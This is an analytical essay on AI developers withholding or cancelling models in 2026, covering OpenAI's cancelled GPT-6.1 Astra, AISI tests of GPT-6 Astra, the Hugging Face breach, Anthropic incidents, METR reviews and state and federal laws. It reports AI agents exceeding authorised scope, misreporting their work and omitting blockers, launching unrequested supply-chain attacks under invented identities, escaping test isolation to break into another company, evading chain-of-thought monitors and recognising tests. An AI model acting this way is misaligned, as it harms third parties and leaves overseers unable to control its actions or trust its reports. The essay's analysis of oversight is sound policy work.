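Google received some of the benefits of a launch before most customers could use Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Carbon had taken first place on an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, with 59 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. The lead was small, so Google had a strong reason to announce Carbon before a rival could overtake it.

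The ranking came from an outside firm, but Google supplied most of the other evidence. It reported that Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them. Google ran these tests with the guardrails off, so the scores describe the version for defenders and do not measure how much the public version helps an attacker. Google also said that serious alerts about misbehaviour in its internal coding systems had fallen by almost 80% compared with Argon. KIberblick pointed out that outsiders could not check such claims while only programme members had the model.

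Each staged release also produced two rounds of news. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) presented Carbon's general availability as the next step after a limited release to cybersecurity companies. The same day, Google could also cite work by agents built on Carbon, which had proved security guarantees for libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). This is useful security work as well as good publicity, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, while a search can only find some of them.

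The usual marketing charge fits these launches poorly because Google did not emphasize the danger. Kavukcuoglu promoted Carbon as evidence of "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", and mentioned caution mainly to explain the wait. A better-founded suspicion is that the preview let Google claim the lead with a model it was not yet ready to sell, an advantage it would have gained whatever reason it gave for the wait.

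Argon's launch also followed months of waiting for a new flagship, which gave Google another reason to announce it as soon as it could. But safety does not seem to explain the wait. Lundy wrote in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, after Alphabet's second-quarter results in July, that Gemini 4 was still in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Google therefore cannot have been holding back a finished model for most of the wait.

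### Who gets left out

The common complaint about these programmes is that they favour organisations that are already powerful. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that Google would not let most organisations use the model and had not published how it would choose those that could. Fairwind's rules have since answered part of this, but Google still decides who is important enough to come first. A small software company may have customers to protect but no prospect of early access. Large security firms can also use early access to improve the services they sell while smaller competitors wait.

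Google replies that a fix to a widely used platform protects millions of people at once, including those who have never heard of Fairwind. This is a good reason to start with the makers of browsers and operating systems. Starting there helps less with specialised software from small suppliers, which those makers do not repair.

Google also points out that any Cloud customer can use CodeMender with its public models. The public models may be nearly as good as the restricted ones at writing patches. On CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, Google reported 71% for Carbon and 68% for Argon, which was already on general sale when Carbon's preview began. Defenders without their own security staff may need money and people more than the newest model. Flynn cited $36 million in funding for 35 cybersecurity clinics, which have given free help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts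 and local utilities.

OpenAI lets individuals apply, which gives independent researchers a route that Fairwind lacks. It still excludes people under 18 and anyone unwilling to show a government ID. Admitting more people makes the programme fairer and helps more defenders, but OpenAI must also check many more applicants, who often can provide less of a record than a bank or a power company could.

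## OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model had exceeded its instructions and misreported its work more than its predecessor. OpenAI and Google vet their security users because some people would use a capable model to attack others, but these faults can harm even customers with no bad intentions.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report and wrote that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old. OpenAI cancelled the release a day before DevDay, its developer conference, which would have been a natural place to present a new model.

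### Two worse results and a better one

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the release was cancelled because GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes these as covering authorised scope and the reporting of actions taken during tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had done better on persistence, meaning it kept working at difficult tasks.

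These faults matter most when a model works as an agent, acting on a user's files and accounts instead of just answering questions. Suppose someone asks an agent to speed up a website, and the agent needs a database password it doesn't have. It can stop and ask, or it can search the user's files for a password and use that. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that asking a system to achieve a goal does not permit it to take every action that might help. If the agent uses a password it found and reports only that the website is faster, the user has no reason to look for the intrusion.

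A model with both faults is worse than either result alone suggests. If a model oversteps in 2% of tasks and fails to mention it in a quarter of those cases, 0.5% of tasks contain an overstep the user doesn't hear about. Doubling both rates quadruples that share to 2%.

The model's better result on persistence may help explain its worse result on scope. In the website example, a persistent model looks for a way around the missing password instead of giving up. Training a model to finish more of its tasks gives it more chances to overstep, unless the training also teaches it when to stop.

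Some headlines made the finding sound more absolute than it was. Gangwar's headline described the model as lying and cheating, whereas Jain had compared it with earlier models. A model can deceive people more often than its predecessor and still do so rarely. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards, which suggests a fixed threshold. OpenAI published no scores at the time, so outsiders learned that the model had got worse in two respects, but not by how much. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, who supported the decision, told the Science Media Centre that the available information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

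OpenAI's claim was specific, but nobody outside the company could check it. It was also unflattering, which makes it harder to argue that the claim was marketing. A warning that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking advertises its skill, but companies buy agents to work unsupervised, and few want one that exceeds its authority and omits this from its report.

Withholding a model protects the public from this kind of fault mainly by limiting how much people use it. Suppose the model does something seriously unauthorised once in 100,000 tasks. If employees give it 10,000 tasks a day, this would happen about once every ten days, and they could be watching for it. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it would happen 100 times a day, in systems that OpenAI does not run.

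### The pause in training

On 25 September, three days before the cancellation, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. Two days later, the Guardian linked the pause to a growing number of reports of AI agents going rogue. By then, OpenAI's own agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an editorial in the AI policy publication Transformer, counted the pause among several recent decisions by OpenAI to stop work on models over similar concerns, alongside its calls to "pace" AI development.

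Pausing training keeps the next model from becoming more capable while the company works out how to control it, but does not change finished models. Cancelling a release keeps a finished model from customers without slowing work on the next one. When the danger comes from how a model behaves, a pause is closer to a remedy, provided that the company uses the time to improve its training and monitoring.

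The pause also made it harder for OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had just stopped training because agents had exceeded their instructions, so it would have had trouble explaining why it was launching an agent that did this more than the one already on sale. The decision could still have been sincere, but it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act if it had not just paused training.

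### The AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

On the day of the cancellation, AISI published test results for GPT-6 Astra, the model that stayed on sale. In 29.2% of runs in simulated software projects, the model carried out attacks that nobody had asked for or approved, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI was looking in particular at supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a component that other people will later install. Open-source projects attract these attacks because they accept code from strangers, though a reviewer usually has to approve it first. According to AISI's account, which Jackson quotes, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. A human attacker would do these things because a trusted identity helps get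 bad code past a reviewer, and a few supportive comments can make a correct objection look mistaken.

OpenAI's own tests had indicated the opposite. Its launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The Hugging Face break-in had prompted the company to build a new test of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, adds a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

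| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more severe misaligned behaviour in simulated Codex tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |
| AISI: unsanctioned attacks in simulated projects | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results can be correct, because they cover different situations. OpenAI designed its new test around a failure it already knew about, and a developer that has studied one failure closely can often train it away. AISI tested other situations and found that the newer model was worse. In discussing GPT-6.1 Astra, Barez warned that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement extends beyond that test.

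The 0% is also uncertain, because a model that never oversteps in 100 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. Codex tasks are a better guide to everyday use, since they come from real work, but they may seldom put the model in a position where an attack would help it. AISI's 29.2% measures the model's behavior in one kind of simulation, not the share of ordinary jobs in which GPT-6 Astra attacks someone.

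The main caveat to AISI's result is that GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know it was in a simulation, and it might have behaved better with real projects at stake. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real". The model's statements that targets were real are imperfect evidence of what it would do outside a test, but they count against the idea that it attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation.

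If a model can recognise a test, both its bad and its good results become harder to trust. GPT-6 Astra might attack in AISI's simulation because it recognises that nothing there is real, or it might stay within scope in OpenAI's test because it recognises that as a test too. This caveat is therefore a reason to doubt OpenAI's figure as well as AISI's.

Unsanctioned attacks are more dangerous when the model is good at carrying them out. In August OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. By 3 September it had decided that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that day to a limited group of organisations and planned to give paying subscribers access within days.

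### Why GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale

OpenAI knew of problems with GPT-6 Astra before AISI published its report. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, has a section on AISI's alignment tests. Gooding's article for the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, also covered the attempted attacks and described failures to stay within scope and gaps in monitoring. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra but cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over a similar fault.

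One explanation is that OpenAI compares each model with the one before it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. If each new model has to behave at least as well as the last, OpenAI should release GPT-6 Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a rule is easy to apply and keeps customers from getting a worse-behaved model as an upgrade.

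But the rule cannot show that any of the models is safe enough. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-2 sizes in 2019 had the same weakness. The rule also makes a release depend on the order in which a company trains its models. Suppose a company trains three models that overstep in 10%, 2% and 4% of tests, in that order. The rule blocks the third because it is worse than the second. Without the second, the company would have released the third as a large improvement over the first.

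OpenAI could also point to its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which include monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's copy of the model uses tools. OpenAI says this takes a significant amount of computing. But it could have monitored GPT-6.1 Astra in the same way, so the monitoring does not explain why it treated the two models differently. OpenAI also reported a weakness in the monitoring. The monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there. When asked to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes get past the monitors. OpenAI pointed out that it had found this mostly by instructing the model to evade them, and that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions.

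Withdrawing a model that customers already use is also much harder than cancelling one they have never seen. Businesses build a model into their products within days, and they would have had to find a replacement. Going back to GPT-5.6 Sol would not obviously have been safer, because although it behaved better in AISI's simulations, it went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in OpenAI's test.

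These are reasonable arguments for not withdrawing GPT-6 Astra overnight. They are a weaker defence of its release on 3 September, when few customers depended on it and OpenAI could still have waited to find out why an outside tester got such different results.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the model's most valuable part, its base model. According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would keep using the base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge and skills, and a second phase of training then shapes how it behaves, for example by rewarding it for completing tasks.

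This makes sense if the faults came from the later training, which OpenAI could redo, but it is riskier if some came from the base model. OpenAI had attributed GPT-6 Astra's better conduct to changes in both phases, including the pre-training data and the later grading of answers, so it had reason to think that both could matter.

OpenAI did use the GPT-6.1 name publicly, but for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, under the same headings as the GPT-6 Astra card.

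The next Astra was GPT-6.2, which probably used the base model that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted it for the hardest professional projects and for better results with less output. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Since OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. In the meantime, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to the public.

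The results on the two faults were mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's summary that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve working as an agent. This suggests that OpenAI had largely reversed the decline in how well its models stayed within scope. But the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work, a problem OpenAI's card covers in a section on "blocker deception".

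An agent might fail to run one of ten checks on a program and report that the work is finished without mentioning the missed check. This is milder than claiming that all ten checks passed, but it may leave the user with the same false belief. Truthful reporting was one of the two grounds on which OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra although it was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting truthfully.

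OpenAI therefore cannot have been following a strict rule that no new model may behave worse than the last. It may have judged the remaining problem small enough to accept, or thought that improvements elsewhere made up for it. The summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra throughout and gives no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers cannot tell how far OpenAI fixed the faults in those 50 days and how far it changed its mind about what was acceptable.

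Other findings make the alignment scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also the first released OpenAI model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the third area in the company's Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with reporting these findings plainly, but had already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned and expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Mowshowitz therefore read similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground. This reading is pessimistic, but the finding on test awareness gives it some support.

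### Who should decide

Jackson agreed with OpenAI's decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a company was making it. Some of the editorial's objections are specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models inside the company. When its agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell officials.

The more general objection is that any developer earns more when it has the best model on the market, and a competitor can take advantage of a delay even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions. Some users responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thought Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had especially strong incentives to dismiss safety concerns because they were behind. The editorial called for governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

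Jackson's complaint is about cases where a company wants to release a dangerous model and nobody else has the authority to stop it. A reader replied that OpenAI had made the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. A company can always decide to hold back its own model, but the reply doesn't address a company that wants to release a dangerous one. If a regulator could veto releases, OpenAI would still be free to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

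The scientists who responded through the Science Media Centre mostly welcomed the decision and wanted more outside control, but they disagreed about slowing down. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown among the leading developers, but thought it would be hard to coordinate a pause, use it well, and find outside evaluators without letting the companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing down "isn't the point", that the more the companies talk about it, the less actually changes, and that governments should set enforceable limits. Baronchelli favoured slowing the deployment of models with unresolved risks while research continues.

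Baronchelli found it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is good, but it poses a bigger problem for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-6.1 Astra. Regulators set a standard for brakes, and a car doesn't meet it just because its brakes fail less often than those of last year's model. Regulators can also order a recall if cars already on the road turn out not to meet the standard.

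No such standard exists yet for AI agents, and one would be hard to write. OpenAI and AISI tested the same two models for unauthorised behaviour and ranked them in opposite orders. A regulator would have preferred GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol based on OpenAI's tests, but would have had reason to block GPT-6 Astra based on AISI's. Baronchelli added that testing agents one at a time may not be enough, because the number of agents working together can change how they behave.

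Government control would therefore still require judgement, and the June order against Anthropic showed that officials can use it clumsily. But whoever made that judgement would answer to somebody other than the company's customers and shareholders. A regulator could also demand the scores that OpenAI did not publish.

### What the law requires

No American law yet requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The state laws mostly require companies to publish, report and, in Illinois, undergo audits. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

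| State | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

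These laws would have done little to reveal the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. But it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and it applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A poor score in an internal evaluation would probably not qualify. An auditor with access to the company's records would be more likely to see it.

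OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September, the day after the cancellation. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could check whether a company followed its own procedure before releasing or cancelling a model, but the accord leaves the decision to the company.

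Three major proposals in Congress would change that, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, as it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see results like those for GPT-6.1 Astra as they came in. It would also make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties, giving them a financial reason to keep agents within their scope. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

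## Models withheld from the public but used inside the company

OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for further work, and other companies also use models that they withhold from customers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased model it called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests in-house.

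### The internal debate of November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills about models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

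They worried about reinforcement learning, in which a company trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. A more capable model finds more ways to earn the reward by cheating, some of which get around safety guardrails. They also worried that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" in the chain of thought that monitors read. If both are true, companies are losing one of their main ways to notice cheating as models get better at it.

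Some sources thought the problems could be fixed. Others proposed keeping future frontier models inside the companies, which could still offer outsiders the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. Still others wanted to stop training new models. A company can adopt the internal-only proposal without its rivals' agreement and without slowing its research, but a model could still deceive the employees who monitor it. Halting training would address that problem, but competition between companies and countries makes a halt difficult. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not pause either, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

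An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the internal-only proposal by saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

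Mills's article is good evidence that the debate took place, but weaker evidence about the models. It contains no test results, and two dozen people cannot represent thousands of employees. But the sources do not look like part of a marketing campaign, because several accused their own executives of being out of touch with the risks or feared that those executives would put profit before safety.

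### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented harm from a model that no customer could use came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on isolated virtual computers, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck escaped their isolation, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers. The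 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The unreleased model powered 95% of them. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack another company. At least one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but considered the goal a reason to continue. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

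OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the significance did not reach those who later led the response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to the test and advised that stopping was not necessary |
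| 5 July | Agents' activity had made an internal service crash | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 19–20 July | An alert exposed agents' activity in OpenAI's own network | Began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion by 16 July, when it announced the breach and said it had reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI did describe the attack as involving "state-of-the-art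 cyber capabilities", which is odd wording for an apology. But it could hardly have kept quiet once Hugging Face had gone to the authorities.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, barred its researchers from using it, and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI (2026) also accepted strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It is now cutting research computers off from the internet and putting two separate layers of network isolation around risky code. It extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which had mostly covered its in-house coding agents, to the training and testing of its frontier models. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also promised to test the alignment of models it uses only internally, including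 those that help train other models.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate partly reflects hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident. The monitor will also work less well if future models hide their reasoning. The rule about pausing may matter more, because on 27 June an alert reached the right people and they let the test continue.

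Releasing the model would not have prevented the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI would presumably have tested any model without its safeguards before selling it. But the model ran inside the company with weaker protections than a customer's copy would have had, and OpenAI found that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

Anthropic has had similar accidents on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, and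 found it in August while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

### Research speed, prestige and unequal defence

A company that withholds its best model from the public can still use it to get ahead of its rivals. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and acknowledged unresolved safety questions about systems that help create more powerful successors. Suppose a withheld model of this kind doubles the speed of a company's research, while the best public model speeds up its rivals' research by half. In six months the company would do twelve months of research at the old pace and its rivals would do nine, putting it three months further ahead. It could then use the resulting model to widen the gap.

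Internal models also bring prestige. Two days after the announcement about the research intern, OpenAI said that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that OpenAI published 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

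Anthropic's most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased research version of Claude. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership, and the announcement came the day after the company's shares began trading.

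Outsiders could check the proof without the model, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through Lean, then ran a second, independently written checker on everything the main theorems depend on, and neither found an error.

But a correct proof shows little about how safe the model is. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and nobody outside Anthropic can find out how well it would do with less expert help, how often it failed, or whether it cheats when a task is too hard. The company can therefore publicize the model's successes without outsiders being able to look for its failures. Companies need not keep such results secret, since mathematicians can use the theorem without access to the model, but readers should not treat an impressive result as evidence that a company has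 the model under control.

Restricted access can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the Hugging Face breach the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The company had to respond with a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the breach. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that AI safety would not be solved "by any single company working in secret". His business depends on open models, so this view is to be expected, and his team did contain the attack with the tools it had, but a defender should not have to be attacked by a model's developer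 before qualifying for that developer's help.

### What a public release would add

The main argument for internal-only use is that a release would add dangers without removing the existing ones. A company that sells a model normally keeps using it internally, so its own agents could still break out of a test. Customers could misuse the model, and competitors could train their own models on its answers. Even a rare fault would occur far more often with millions of users. If a company's staff doubt that they can control a model, releasing it so that outsiders can study it would be reckless.

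Withholding a model from the public protects much less against the model's own misbehavior than against misuse. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was less likely to come from external use than from internal use. This is plausible because a model used inside the company may work on its successors' code and training data, which customers cannot give it access to. If Anthropic is right, keeping a misaligned model internal removes only the smaller part of the catastrophic risk.

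A company that withholds a model from the public can still let outside evaluators test it and inspect how staff use it. This adds far less risk than a public release and would answer much of the complaint about secrecy, though not the complaint about unequal advantage.

### What METR could and could not check

Research on governing internal use is fairly new. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that there appeared to be no such governance. It warned that a misaligned model could corrupt the research it was helping with, and that a company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

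METR has tried out some of the missing oversight. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, whether customers or staff were using them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot it ran in those two months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents inside the companies. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it.

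In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because their judgement relied on the limits of July's models, it may no longer apply to the internal models of November if those are as powerful as Mills's sources say.

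Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the company's account of its models and did not investigate the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

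Access has improved since then. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff office space, computers and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses that the METR staff publish.

A company can still remove confidential information from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. But readers have to trust METR about how the redacted evidence supports those conclusions, and METR wrote that much of it was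 open to several interpretations.

OpenAI set tighter limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three people from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jackson and Ford report that they had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the reading. They could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI did not let them use the unreleased model. OpenAI may have had good reasons to restrict access to that model, but without it the investigators could not test their explanations of its behaviour.

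SE Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR cannot serve as a check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The criticism of METR's independence is fair, and METR discloses those ties. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. Its lack of authority is the harder problem, because METR can publish a warning but cannot make a company stop using a model.

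The law gives governments some information about internal use but little control over it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developers write these assessments themselves, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

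## How far commercial motives explain the cases

A company can profit from a model it keeps from the public, and critics suspect that profit is often the reason for holding it back. The main cases differ in ways that help test that suspicion. The table counts days from each model's public announcement.

| Case | Danger claimed | Evidence published | Who had access | Days to general release | What ended the restriction |
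|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | People could mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | Language scores at first, later surveys and detector tests | Everyone for smaller versions, a few research partners for larger ones | 264 | OpenAI saw little added harm and no known misuse; similar models were already public |
| Mythos-class models (2026) | Attackers could find and exploit software flaws | Working exploits, patched flaws, tests by AISI | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | 63 | New classifiers, which still block most hacking help |
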